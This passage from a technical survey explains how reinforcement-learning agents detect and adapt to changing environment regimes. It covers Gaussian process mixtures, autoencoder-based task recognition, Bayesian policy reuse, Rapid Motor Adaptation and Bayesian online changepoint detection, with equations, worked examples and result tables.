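$$P(\text{regime } k) \propto N_{jk} + \beta\,\mathbb{1}[k=j], \qquad P(\text{new regime}) \propto \zeta,$$

where $N_{jk}$ is the number of times that a step in regime $j$ was followed by one in regime $k$, and $\beta$ is a "sticky" bonus for staying.

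Suppose the walker has spent 300 steps with weak motors and 100 with healthy ones, and its motors are now healthy. The Chinese restaurant process gives weak motors a probability of about 75% at the next step because that group is larger. Suppose also that a healthy step was followed by another healthy step 99 times and by a weak one once. With $\beta$ at 1 and $\zeta$ at 0.1, the new prior gives healthy motors 98.9%, weak motors 1% and a new regime 0.1%.

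The bonus matters most just after the agent creates a regime, when it has no record of what follows that regime. For the half-cheetah, Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and $\zeta$ to 1.5. One step into a new regime, the prior gives 40% to staying and 60% to creating another, so the agent relies on the likelihood to avoid creating a run of unnecessary regimes.

Each regime's model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the result of an action by comparing the current situation with stored examples and giving similar ones more weight. Its predictions are less certain where it has few examples. Because a Gaussian process with no data is already a probability distribution over possible dynamics, it gives a new regime a sensible likelihood without pretraining. Of the three methods, this is the closest to the average that the exact theory requires. Only the settings of the Gaussian process, such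 as how quickly similarity falls with distance, are still a single best guess, taken from a model trained on all the data so far.

At every step, the agent assigns the latest transition to the single most probable regime, adds it to that regime's data, and plans its next action with that regime's model. It never revisits an assignment, so early mistakes can create regimes that shouldn't exist. To remove them, the agent waits until a new regime has collected 5 to 15 transitions, depending on the task, and merges it into an older one if their predictions are close enough. If the environment seems to change again before then, the agent also merges the new regime into a similar neighbour.

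The agent also limits its stored data, because the computation needed for prediction grows with the cube of the number of examples. When a regime reaches 1,500 transitions, the agent keeps a representative 1,300, which reduces the computation by about 35%. For the half-cheetah, it keeps 1,800 when a regime reaches 2,000.

### How the Gaussian process mixture performed

Xu and colleagues used three simulated tasks. In the first, a cart had to swing up a pole whose length and mass changed. In the second, the half-cheetah's torso mass alternated between 14 and 34. In the third, a car had to turn left at an intersection while another car took one of three routes. Each regime lasted three episodes.

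The DPNN baseline is a mixture of neural networks with the Chinese restaurant prior. It is similar to MOLe but starts new groups from a network trained on all the data, without MAML. The other baselines each used one model: a Gaussian process, a neural network, an attentive neural process (a neural approximation of a Gaussian process) or a MAML network. The table averages the rewards that Xu and colleagues report for each regime.

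| Method | Pole on cart | Half-cheetah | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Gaussian processes | 181.2 | 35.1 | 56.0 |
| DPNN | 177.9 | −41.1 | 41.8 |
| One Gaussian process | 173.4 | −9.3 | 45.7 |
| One neural network | 170.8 | 14.7 | 30.8 |
| One attentive neural process | 169.6 | −12.5 | 47.9 |
| MAML | 139.4 | −60.9 | 39.6 |

Comparing the mixture with the single Gaussian process isolates the gain from grouping, which was under 5% on the pole task, about a fifth at the intersection, and very large on the half-cheetah. The agent detected the changes in all three tasks, with a delay that Xu and colleagues attribute partly to the sticky prior. When they used the Chinese restaurant prior instead, the agent assigned steps to environments less accurately on the pole task.

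The comparison with DPNN doesn't test MOLe directly, because MOLe depends heavily on its pretrained weights. The MAML baseline was pretrained on only ten episodes per regime, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it might do better with more.

The reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, liked the method but raised doubts. One thought the merging rules and the single best assignment were ad hoc, because a Bayesian model should have a proper posterior for every quantity. Two thought the environments were too simple, and one of them asked whether Gaussian processes would still beat neural networks in higher dimensions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the calculations become intractable as the amount and dimension of the data grow.

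A reviewer also asked whether the number of models could grow too large, because the agent never considers merging a regime once that regime has enough data. Xu and colleagues give no bound on the number. To find out which part of the method helped, the same reviewer asked for a mixture of neural networks with the sticky prior. Xu and colleagues added one, and it performed about as well as DPNN. The advantage in reward therefore seems to come mostly from the Gaussian processes, which learn from little data, and less from the sticky prior.

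### When regimes switch within an episode

Xu and colleagues write that their method doesn't require changes to fall between episodes, but the regimes they used always lasted for whole episodes. Ren, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution*, tested the method on a pole-and-cart task where the regime switched during the episode. The cart's motor worked normally in one regime, and in the other it either pushed in the wrong direction or delivered only a fraction of the intended force.

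With the reversed motor, the Gaussian process mixture earned an average return of 3.5, while an agent that always knew the current regime earned 84.5. With a motor at half strength, they earned 49.6 and 86.9. Ren and colleagues explain that the mixture adapts too slowly for frequent switches and mislabels many steps.

Their own method earned 85.4 and 88.4 without being told the regime. It learns a full table of switching probabilities, like the matrix $X$ in the hidden-mode model, and gives the policy its current belief about the regime as an extra input. The prior for the table is a sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process. Each regime has its own probabilities for which regime comes next, and the hierarchy makes all of them refer to one shared list of regimes.

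The designer must still set an upper limit on the number of regimes. In case it is too high, Ren and colleagues calculate how much time the agent would spend in each regime in the long run and delete any that fall below a threshold. In a task with two real regimes, they tried limits from 4 to 20. The third most common regime took up less than 1% of the time with limits up to 10, and roughly 1% to 2% with a limit of 20.

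This method can also merge regimes that don't need different behaviour. With the half-strength motor and a high threshold, it kept only one meaningful regime and still solved the task, because both original regimes required the cart to push in the same direction. Some loss is unavoidable however good the models are, because the agent can recognise a switch only from the state that follows it and so risks at least one badly chosen action each time.

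Recent work applies the Dirichlet process to latent vectors, which are learned numerical summaries of a task, rather than to environment models. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to infer how many kinds of task the agent has encountered. *Continually Evolving Skill Knowledge in Vision Language Action Model* (2025) uses a hierarchical version for robots, so that different tasks can share skills. Grouping vectors takes less computation than comparing the predictions of many networks, but the groups depend on how the network that produces the vectors arranges them. If that network produces nearly the same vector for healthy and weak motors, no prior can separate them.

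## Can an agent recognise a familiar environment from observations or returns?

An agent with a library of policies can choose among them by comparing its current observations with those it saw while learning each policy, or a policy's current returns with its earlier ones. Unlike LLIRL, which retrieves the policy whose environment model gives the new data the highest likelihood, neither method needs environment models. Both are simpler than modelling the dynamics, but each ignores some information, so certain regimes become hard or impossible to tell apart.

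### Recognition from images

*Continual Reinforcement Learning via Autoencoder-Driven Task and New Environment Recognition* (Erden, Gasmi and Faltings, 2025) introduces AE-CL, which gives each environment its own policy network and autoencoder. The autoencoder compresses each image through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. Because the middle layer cannot hold the whole image, the autoencoder learns the features that its training images share, and it rebuilds unfamiliar images badly.

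The agent collects images while it learns a policy and trains an autoencoder on them once the policy has converged. To set a limit on the reconstruction error, it averages the error over batches of held-out images, fits a normal distribution to those averages, and takes the 90th percentile. At the start of each later episode, it passes its observations through every autoencoder in the library. It picks the autoencoder with the lowest error among those below their own limits and runs the matching policy. If no error is below its limit, the agent trains a new policy and autoencoder.

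Each autoencoder needs its own error limit because some environments are harder to rebuild than others. In an invented example, the autoencoder for a cluttered game typically rebuilds that game's images with an error of 0.05, and the autoencoder for a plain game rebuilds its own with an error of 0.01. The plain game's autoencoder rebuilds the cluttered images with an error of 0.03. With a shared limit of 0.04, an agent playing the cluttered game would reject the right autoencoder and accept the wrong one. With limits of 0.08 for the cluttered game's autoencoder and 0.02 for the plain game's, it would choose correctly.

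For Atari games, Erden and colleagues raised the cutoff percentage from 90% to 99% because the games look more alike. This moves the limit from 1.28 to 2.33 standard deviations above the mean error, so the agent accepts more images as familiar, although they call the change stricter. The agent then creates fewer needless new networks but is more likely to mistake a new game for an old one.

The experiments tested AE-CL on three small grid worlds from the Minigrid collection (avoiding moving obstacles, crossing a gap in lava, and opening a door with a key) and on three Atari games (Breakout, Pong and BeamRider). For each set, the agent learned the three tasks in turn and then played 90 episodes, 30 from each task in random order. In a second test, called ongoing performance, tasks kept arriving and the agent trained on each only the first time it appeared. The baseline was a single network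 that learned all three tasks in sequence. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test | AE-CL | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| Minigrid, after three tasks | 0.907 | 0.324 |
| Atari, after three tasks | 0.945 | 0.310 |
| Minigrid, ongoing | 0.895 | 0.283 |
| Atari, ongoing | 0.942 | 0.319 |

The single network's scores are close to one third because it played the latest task well and failed at the other two. AE-CL created exactly three policies in every run. In a sample of 50 Minigrid episodes, it failed only once, when it recognised the environment correctly but the policy walked into lava.

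Separate networks cannot overwrite one another, so these scores mainly measure whether the agent can pick the right network of the three. The test was fairly easy because the tasks differed visibly, each stayed available until its policy had converged, and the environment could change only between episodes, since the agent chooses a policy once per episode. Erden and colleagues left out other baselines because they knew of no comparable method that worked without task labels or replayed data. MOLe also infers the regime without either, although it needs pretraining and its published tests used joint angles and speeds instead of images.

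In *Continual State Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning using Generative Replay*, Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2018) tested an earlier detector on a subtler visual difference. Their two rooms were identical except for the colour of the items the agent had to collect, red in one and green in the other. They trained a variational autoencoder on the first room and compared two batches of its reconstruction errors with Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ without assuming that both sets of data are equally spread. Over 5,000 repetitions, the test detected every change of room and correctly found no change 99.5% of the time when the room was the same.

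These figures show that the two rooms are easy to separate, given plenty of data. Each batch held ten values, and each value was an average over 20 episodes of 500 steps, so one batch represents 100,000 steps of experience. An agent that waited for a full batch after a change would respond very slowly. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues did not measure the smallest batch that would separate the rooms.

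Their detector also cannot identify which familiar room the agent is in, because it has only one autoencoder. After a change, the agent trains that autoencoder to rebuild both rooms, using images from the new room mixed with generated images of the old one. The error on the first room was about a quarter of what it was without the generated images. But an autoencoder that rebuilds both rooms well will not raise an alarm when the first room comes back. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues want this behaviour because they aim to detect when the autoencoder needs more training. An agent that has to choose between stored policies needs separate autoencoders, as in AE-CL, or some other record of which room is which.

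### Environments that look the same

If the red items in the first room became worthless and the agent had to avoid them, every image would look the same, the autoencoder would reconstruct it equally well, and AE-CL would keep using the old policy. Erden and colleagues acknowledge this limit and assume that a new task always comes with a visible change.

A weakened motor causes the same problem, because AE-CL chooses at the start of an episode, when the walker's posture does not depend on its motors. Choosing later might not help much. The weak walker would soon stumble into unusual postures, but AE-CL trains each autoencoder on observations from the whole learning period, including early episodes when a healthy walker also stumbled. The autoencoder may therefore reconstruct observations of a fall as accurately as those of a normal stride.

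Erden and colleagues propose to handle changes in reward by adding the reward to the autoencoder's input and output. They describe this as an easy extension but did not test it. It may not be enough, because the reward would be one number among many. An Atari image in their experiments has 7,056 pixels, so even a large error in the reward would hardly change the average error. Giving the reward more weight would fix this.

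The second difficulty is that an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. If the middle layer learns to pass the reward through, the network will reproduce a surprising reward as accurately as an expected one. MOSAIC-MR's reward predictors avoid this by predicting the reward from the observation and action, so the reward is not part of the input. Third, AE-CL chooses its policy before the episode has produced any reward, so the agent would have to reconsider its choice as rewards arrived. In many Minigrid tasks, the first reward comes only at the goal.

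None of this would reveal the weak motor directly. To detect it directly, the network would need the state, the action and the next state together, which would in effect make it an environment model.

Another option is to act and see what happens. Jia, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRE*, study controllers that start from the same observation in different hidden regimes, for example when an invisible force pushes a body off its target. At that starting point, their agent sends short test commands of +0.45 and −0.45 along each action dimension and records

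$$s_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\,\text{sign}(u_{n,d}),$$

where $u_{n,d}$ is the test command in dimension $d$ and $r_n$ is the outcome score that follows. If pushing right scores 0.2 and pushing left scores 0.6, then $s_d$ is −0.2, which suggests that the hidden force points right. The agent compares these numbers with a stored set for each known regime. A clear match ends the test early and brings back the old controller. If there is still no match after at most 24 test steps, the agent creates a new entry, as long as one of its six slots is free.

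When a new regime combined two earlier ones, the agent could start from both stored controllers. Across three kinds of simulated control task, it needed about 40% fewer interactions than a fresh controller to reach the target performance. The tests are brief, but they work best when regimes reward opposite actions. A weaker motor would shrink the differences in score without reversing them, so they would be harder to tell from noise in 24 steps.

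### Recognition from returns

A policy's return needs no images or extra networks, and the agent observes it anyway. Bayesian policy reuse, introduced by Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015) in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, turns it into a way of choosing from a library. The agent has a set of policies $\pi$ and a set of known regimes $\tau$, and it keeps a belief $\beta(\tau)$, the probability that the current environment is like regime $\tau$. After each episode it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

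$$\beta_t(\tau) \propto P(\sigma_t \mid \tau, \pi_t)\,\beta_{t-1}(\tau).$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy the agent has just run, and $\sigma_t$ is a signal from that episode, often the return but possibly anything that correlates with how well the policy did. The probabilities $P(\sigma \mid \tau, \pi)$ come from an earlier training phase, in which the designer labels each regime and the agent runs every policy in it. Bayesian policy reuse therefore needs regime labels during that phase but not afterwards.

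Their first example is a golfing robot that cannot judge distance. It has four clubs, which hit the ball about 215, 180, 150 and 115 yards, and records of how each club did on holes 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards away. On a new hole 179 yards away, it starts with the longest club and overshoots by 35 yards. It can tell only that the ball landed 20 to 50 yards too far. Of the four known holes, the 170-yard one makes that result most likely, so the robot switches to the 180-yard club for its second shot, which is the right choice, without trying the other two.

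The gain is larger with a bigger library. In a simulated wildlife reserve, a drone had to find poachers who could be at any of 68 locations, with one stored policy for each. Several versions of the algorithm settled on an answer in about 15 episodes, while trying every policy in turn could take 68, because each episode changes the probability of many locations at once. However, the training phase has to cover every policy in every regime, which is 4,624 combinations.

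The update has no term for a change of regime. It is the belief update for hidden modes with the switching probability set to zero, so a settled belief takes a long time to reverse. In the golf example, after three shots the remaining uncertainty was zero to four decimal places. Rosman and colleagues designed the method for short tasks that stay the same throughout, which makes it *known start*. A later version, BPR+, targets opponents who switch between strategies. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, it begins with an empty library, treats low performance as a sign that the opponent has switched, and stores what it learned about the old strategy in case it returns.

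### When two regimes earn the same

The return reduces a whole episode to one number, and two regimes can easily produce similar returns. With motors 30% weaker, the walker's loss of return is only about half the normal variation between episodes. If the agent initially considers weak motors and full strength equally likely, and then observes the average return for weak motors, its belief in weak motors rises only to 54%. It would need about 20 such episodes, or 10,000 decisions, to reach 95%. With motors 40% weaker, the loss is about ten times as large, and one episode is enough to identify the regime.

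Confusing two environments can do harm when the current policy earns the same in both but another policy in the library would not. The agent can then run the current policy indefinitely without learning which environment it is in. Rosman and colleagues treat two tasks as the same type if every stored policy earns nearly the same in both, and confusing such tasks loses the agent almost no return.

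To get out of this, the agent has to choose policies partly for what they would reveal. Rosman and colleagues compared several rules for this choice in the wildlife reserve. The fastest was expected improvement, which favours the policy most likely to beat the best return the agent currently expects. A rule that chose the apparently best policy 70% of the time and a random one otherwise had not settled after 50 episodes.

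Exploration does not help much if nearly all wrong choices earn the same return. Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018) analyse this case in *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents*. Suppose an agent must cooperate with a partner that follows one of five strategies, and any mismatch earns zero. The agent tries the policy for strategy 1 and earns zero. This rules out strategy 1, but the other four remain equally likely. The agent needs three episodes on average to find the match, no better than trying the policies in random order.

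Zheng and colleagues therefore have the agent record the partner's actions as well. The agent fits a model of the partner's behaviour, measures how far it is from the stored model of each strategy, and multiplies its belief in each strategy by a factor based on that distance. This separates strategies that give the same return, but it works only if the hidden change is in another agent whose actions are visible. To detect a new strategy, the agent checks how probable its recent returns are under each known strategy, and starts learning if the average probability stays below a set threshold for all of them.

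A robot on its own can get more information from what happens at each step than from the return alone. Rosman and colleagues tested this with a simulated telephone service that had to work out which of 20 language models suited a caller. Every call ended in a return of either 10 or −3. Over 1,000 calls, an agent that used the sequence of states lost the least reward, followed by one that used individual rewards and then one that used the return. All three eventually found the right model. Rosman and colleagues designed the task so that the state sequence carried the most information, so the ranking shows that a richer signal can help, but not how much it would help in other tasks.

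Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model*, measured it in continuous control. Their agent fits a model of the rewards or next states in each known regime and updates its belief at every step, so it can switch policy in the middle of an episode. They compared it with a return-based version over ten episodes on each new task, with ten trials:

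| Task | Transitions | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 259.8 | 224.1 |
| Ant with different goals and leg-motor strengths | −56.9 | −96.5 |
| Humanoid with different goals | 1,196.6 | 1,108.8 |

The transition-based agent did better in each case, mostly because it often found a good policy during the first episode. But it needs environment models, which return-based retrieval was meant to avoid, and training them takes data. On the ant, models trained on 1,000 transitions led to an average return of −231, far worse than using the return alone. With 10,000 transitions the two methods performed about equally, and with 50,000 the transition-based agent was clearly better.

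BPR+ also has trouble detecting sudden switches in environments without episodes because it relies on reward, according to *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024).

### Reusing several policies at once

AE-CL and Bayesian policy reuse each choose one policy, but a new regime may have something in common with several old ones. In *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation*, Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) instead search the library for a combination of policies. Their method, AMSC, uses one network with fixed weights. Each policy is a mask that switches individual weights on or off according to a score the agent learns for each weight.

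To search the library, the agent represents its current task by a sample of states, actions and rewards. It matches the sample to a fixed set of reference points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible, as in the Wasserstein distance. It then records the difference between each reference point and the data matched to it, and combines these differences into one vector. The agent compares this vector with the stored vector of every earlier task by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

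The agent then rescales the similarities to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the library, and applies sparsemax. Like softmax, this function produces weights that add up to 1, but it gives weak candidates a weight of exactly zero. If four old tasks have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two get 66% and 34% and the others get nothing. When the agent selects two old masks, it gives the new mask one third of the total weight and the old ones 44% and 22%. The agent repeats the search as it gathers data.

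AMSC needs no label or description of the task, but the experimenter tells it when each task begins and ends. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes task identity, which an agent uses to decide how to behave, from task boundaries, which it uses to decide when to consolidate what it has learned. AMSC relies on boundaries. At each one it freezes the finished mask and starts another, which makes it *known start*.

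Nath and colleagues tested it on 28 decision-tree tasks, 16 Minigrid tasks and 10 robot-arm tasks, with seven runs each. The table gives average performance during training, followed by forward transfer after the slash. Forward transfer is positive if earlier tasks helped the agent learn, negative if they hindered it, and zero if it learned as it would have from scratch.

| Method | Decision trees | Minigrid | Robot arm |
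|---|---|---|---|
| AMSC | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.73 / 0.54 | 0.48 / −1.21 |
| All old masks, learned weights | 0.27 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.23 | 0.53 / 0.12 |
| Learning from scratch | 0.22 / 0 | 0.23 / 0 | 0.41 / 0 |

On the first two sets, choosing the right sources made most of the difference. When Nath and colleagues kept the weights but assigned them to randomly chosen masks, performance fell to 0.35 and 0.36. They also measured how much each old policy helped on each new task, and this correlated with similarity (0.67 for the decision trees and 0.48 for Minigrid). One replay-based method did slightly better than AMSC on the decision trees, at 0.96, but its forgetting score was 0.54. AMSC's was necessarily zero, because finished masks never change. That score shows that the old policies survive intact, but it does not test whether the agent could tell that an old task had returned.

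The robot-arm result is less encouraging. AMSC performed better than learning from scratch on average, but its forward transfer was strongly negative. This can happen because forward transfer divides the gain or loss on each task by the room for improvement, so losses on easy tasks count heavily. If an agent learning from scratch averages 0.95 on a task and AMSC averages 0.50, the forward transfer for that task is −9. By the ninth task, AMSC was giving 78% of the weight to old masks, compared with 46% when the agent learned the weights. Nath and colleagues suggest that different layers of the network need different mixtures, which a single similarity score cannot provide.

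The rescaling step may make this worse because it keeps only the relative order and spacing of the similarities. Values of 0.09, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.02 would produce the same weights as the example above. AMSC therefore borrows from its library even when nothing in it is relevant, and Nath and colleagues list learning when to abstain as future work.

It also standardises the states within each sample. If weaker motors halved every joint speed, the standardised speeds would match those of a healthy robot, and only the rewards would differ.

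## Can a single policy adapt without a library?

An agent can also adapt without declaring a change point or storing a library of policies. The designer trains one policy on many simulated regimes before deployment and gives it a summary of its recent experience along with the current state. If the walker's motors weaken, its motions over the last half second no longer match its commands, so the summary changes and the gait changes with it.

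The agent uses the summary in place of the parameter it can't observe. The methods below differ in how the agent learns to estimate that parameter and how much of its past it uses.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

The simplest version, domain randomisation, has no summary. The simulator draws friction, payload and motor strength at random, and the policy learns to do well on average. It learns one command for each posture, whatever the regime, so the robot tends to walk everywhere as cautiously as the worst surfaces require.

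Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) added the missing information in *RMA*. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, controls the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot with 12 motors. Training takes place entirely in simulation, in two stages.

In the first stage, the simulator provides the true values of seventeen numbers that describe the environment: the extra mass and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction, and the height of the ground under the feet. An encoder network compresses them into a latent vector of eight numbers, which the policy receives with the robot's state and previous action. The encoder and the policy are trained together to maximize reward, so the vector comes to represent whatever matters for choosing an action. This stage takes 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about 139 days of walking, and runs in a day on one desktop computer.

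A real robot can't look up its friction or motor strength, so in the second stage another network, the adaptation module, learns to predict the eight numbers from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. This is possible because the motion that follows a command depends on the environment. The true vector $z$ is available in simulation, so the module learns by minimising the squared error $\|\hat z - z\|^2$ between its estimate $\hat z$ and $z$.

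Kumar and colleagues trained the module on histories collected while the policy walked with the module's own estimates, which were random at first, and paired those histories with the true vectors. If the policy had walked with the true vectors instead, the module would have trained only on good walking, and it would not have learned what to estimate after its first mistake made the robot stumble.

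On the robot, both networks are frozen. The policy sends commands 100 times a second, and the module updates the vector 10 times a second.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method in simulation with a 1% chance of an environment change at every step, or about one change per second. This is *any step* on the scale introduced earlier. Each row of the table averages results from three trained policies, with 1,000 episodes each.

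| What the policy receives | Success | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| The true vector | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
| The module's estimate (Rapid Motor Adaptation) | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Nothing (randomised training only) | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| An estimate of all 17 numbers | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| No updated vector (module switched off) | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| A vector tuned on 40,000 steps in the test environment | 41.7% | 0.95 m |

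The module closes about four fifths of the gap between randomised training and perfect knowledge. These figures are averages over whole episodes, so they don't measure recovery time directly. But the environment changed every second, so an agent that took a second to recover would hardly ever be right. The module earned 99.8% of the reward that the true vector earned, against 90% with the module switched off, which suggests that it usually recovers in less than a second. The tuned vector did worst because tuning took 40,000 steps, or nearly seven minutes of walking, which is too slow for such frequent changes.

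The robot succeeded less often with estimates of all 17 numbers than with no estimates. Kumar and colleagues point out that different combinations of some parameters can have identical effects on what the robot senses. For instance, a heavier load and weaker motors may both make the legs move less than commanded. A network that has to identify the cause will often be wrong, but one that only has to determine how the gait should change can be right in either case.

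The clearest record of the real robot recovering comes from a test in which it crossed an oil-covered plastic sheet with plastic wrapped around its feet. In one trial, the feet began to slip after about two seconds. The estimated vector shifted, the knee torques rose, and the gait roughly regained its earlier rhythm. The vector correctly stayed at its new value because the surface was still slippery. The robot got across in 90% of runs. Kumar and colleagues put the time to adapt at under a second. Domberg and Schildbach's model car, which retrained its networks as it drove, needed about eight minutes, but unlike a robot with frozen weights, it could learn things that its simulator had never contained.

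### Learning the vector without the answers

Rapid Motor Adaptation needs a simulator that can report the true friction. An agent that learns from its own experience has no such answers, but it can still learn a useful vector by asking whether the vector helps it predict. An encoder $q(z \mid \tau)$ reads a stretch of experience $\tau$ and produces a probability distribution over the vector $z$. A decoder then predicts each next state and reward from the state, the action and $z$. The two networks train together to maximise

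$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_t \log p(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t, z)\Big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The decoder already has the state and action, so $z$ can help only by encoding what differs between regimes. The second term penalizes the encoder for moving away from the prior $p(z)$, the distribution expected before seeing any data, which discourages it from encoding noise. Together, the two terms form a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. This technique is called variational inference. VariBAD, a widely used method for tasks that stay fixed, applies it to a whole episode at a time.

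In LILAC, Xie and colleagues made the prior a recurrent network that predicts the next episode's vector from those of earlier episodes. The agent makes this prediction before each episode, and the policy uses it until the episode ends. Afterward, the encoder computes a better-informed vector from the recorded episode, and the recurrent network uses it to make the next prediction. Unlike the A1's controller, the agent keeps training all its networks, using a replay buffer of past episodes.

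In one of their experiments, a simulated robot arm had to reach a hidden target that moved 0.5 radians around a circle after every episode. An agent that learns one average behaviour aims near the centre and misses by about one radius. An agent that remembers the last target perfectly and returns to it misses by about half a radius ($2\sin 0.25 \approx 0.49$). Only an agent that has learned the rotation can predict the new target and go straight to it.

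LILAC earned higher and steadier returns than three standard algorithms on this task and on three others: a half-cheetah with changing winds and target speeds, a small legged robot with changing payloads, and a two-dimensional world without episode resets. Each method had three runs. On the arm, LILAC's return was nearly the same whether the target moved 0.2 or 0.8 radians per episode, but somewhat lower than when the target stayed fixed. Xie and colleagues attribute this drop to imprecise predictions.

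LILAC's advantage depends on changes following a pattern. If a motor fails without any sign in earlier episodes, LILAC predicts the wrong vector, and the policy uses it until the episode ends. Xie and colleagues list the fixed vector as a limitation. They suggest updating it during the episode and using ideas from change-point detection to handle unannounced changes.

A single vector also mixes every kind of change. *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent one set of hidden factors for the dynamics and another for the reward, much as MOSAIC-MR separates its predictors. Each set evolves by its own learned rule, so the motors can drift while the target speed jumps. The method, FANS-RL, also learns on-off masks that record which earlier state variables, actions and factors influence each part of the next state. For the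 walker, the masks might show that a motor factor affects the knee's speed and that the target speed affects only the reward. The policy then needs only the variables and factors that can influence a present or future reward.

Feng and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, an agent can fully recover the masks from data if it can observe the normally hidden factors, though observing them removes most of the difficulty. When the factors stay hidden, the agent can't determine how many there are, but it can still recover how states, actions and rewards influence one another and which state variables the changes affect. This is useful because an agent that knows that only the knee has changed doesn't have to relearn everything else.

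FANS-RL assumes a fixed pattern of influences, so a change can switch one off, as when a motor dies, but can't add one, as when a cable snags and ties two legs together. For abrupt changes within an episode, Feng and colleagues also assume that the changes fall at the same steps in every episode. An agent could then learn the schedule from a clock, so the problem is easier than *any step*. In their tests on simulated control and robot manipulation, FANS-RL earned higher returns than earlier methods while using a smaller representation.

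### How long has the current regime lasted?

All of these methods need a way to determine how much of the past still describes the present. Rapid Motor Adaptation always uses half a second of history, and LILAC uses a whole episode. If the regime changed 20 steps ago, the ideal window is the last 20 steps, and the agent has to infer that from the data.

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) solved this problem for general streams of data. Its algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is how long the current regime has lasted. It assumes that a change occurs at each step with probability $H$, which is $1/\lambda$ if regimes last $\lambda$ steps on average, and that each new regime's parameters are independent of the last one's.

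Let $w_t(g)$ be the weight of the hypothesis that the current regime produced exactly the last $g$ observations. When observation $x_t$ arrives, each hypothesis either grows by one step or gives way to a new regime:

$$w_t(g+1) = (1-H)\,p(x_t \mid \text{last } g \text{ observations})\,w_{t-1}(g),$$

$$w_t(1) = H\,p_0(x_t)\sum_g w_{t-1}(g).$$

Here $p_0$ is the prediction for a regime about which the agent knows nothing yet. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. (Adams and MacKay place the change after an observation instead of before it, which only shifts the labels by one step.)

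Suppose the chance of a change is 1 in 100 per step, and each observation is 20 times likelier under the new regime than under the old one. Before the first observation, the odds are 99 to 1 against a change. After it, they are 99 to 20, so the probability of a change is about 17%. After the second observation, the probability is about 81%, with 77% for a change before the first observation and 4% for a change just before the second. After the third, it is about 99%.

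The constant factor of 20 is a simplification, because a new regime's predictions start vague and become more precise as data arrive. In the invented walker example, a healthy knee speeds up by 0.8 units with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a regime with no data predicts 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.54. Suppose the motors drop to half strength and every reading is 0.4. The first reading is 2.6 times as likely under the new regime as under the healthy one. Each reading refines the new regime's prediction, so the factor rises to 5.4 for the second reading, 6.1 for the third and 6.4 for the fourth. The probability of a change is 2.5% after the first reading, then 14%, 51% and 87%.

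CUSUM determines whether to raise an alarm. The run length also shows the agent which data to pool, and it needs no threshold, although the designer has to supply $H$ and the vague prediction $p_0$. The list of run-length hypotheses grows by one at every step. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the long runs whose total probability falls below a limit such as 1 in 10,000, which keeps the average work per step roughly proportional to the expected length of a regime.

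They demonstrated the method on measurements from a drilled well, on share prices and on the dates of coal-mine disasters. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) applies the same calculation to an agent's rewards and credits Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu with deriving it independently in 2007.

The original algorithm treats observations within a regime as independent, but a robot's successive postures depend on one another. SeCBAD, a method by Chen and colleagues, avoids much of this problem by scoring each transition given the state and action before it. For every possible run length $g$, SeCBAD's encoder reads only the last $g$ steps and produces a latent vector. The decoder uses that vector to predict the next state and reward, and SeCBAD updates the weight of $g$ based on how accurate the prediction is. The policy then receives the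 vector for the most probable run length, including how uncertain each component is.

VariBAD, by contrast, learns a vector from which it must reconstruct the entire episode. If the episode contains five equally long regimes, only a fifth of what it reconstructs comes from the current one, and the vector drifts towards an average. Chen and colleagues tested this with a simulated ant that had to run in a changing direction. They kept the average regime length constant and raised the episode length from 100 steps to 500. SeCBAD's reward per step barely changed, while VariBAD's fell as the number of regimes grew.

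In a longer look at the same task, the agents trained with VariBAD, with an ordinary recurrent network and with a vector re-inferred at every step all stayed near one spot. The SeCBAD agent slowed after each change, turned, and sped up again, though when one change of direction was very small, it treated the old and new directions as a single regime. On the half-cheetah, where a single step can reveal the target direction or speed, the recurrent and per-step agents also did fairly well. Inferring the run length therefore seems to help mainly when the agent needs several steps of evidence.

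The designer's guess about $H$ had little effect on SeCBAD's performance. The method did about as well with a constant chance of 1 in 80 as with a more accurate prior estimated from simulated regimes, because the evidence from the transitions outweighed either prior.

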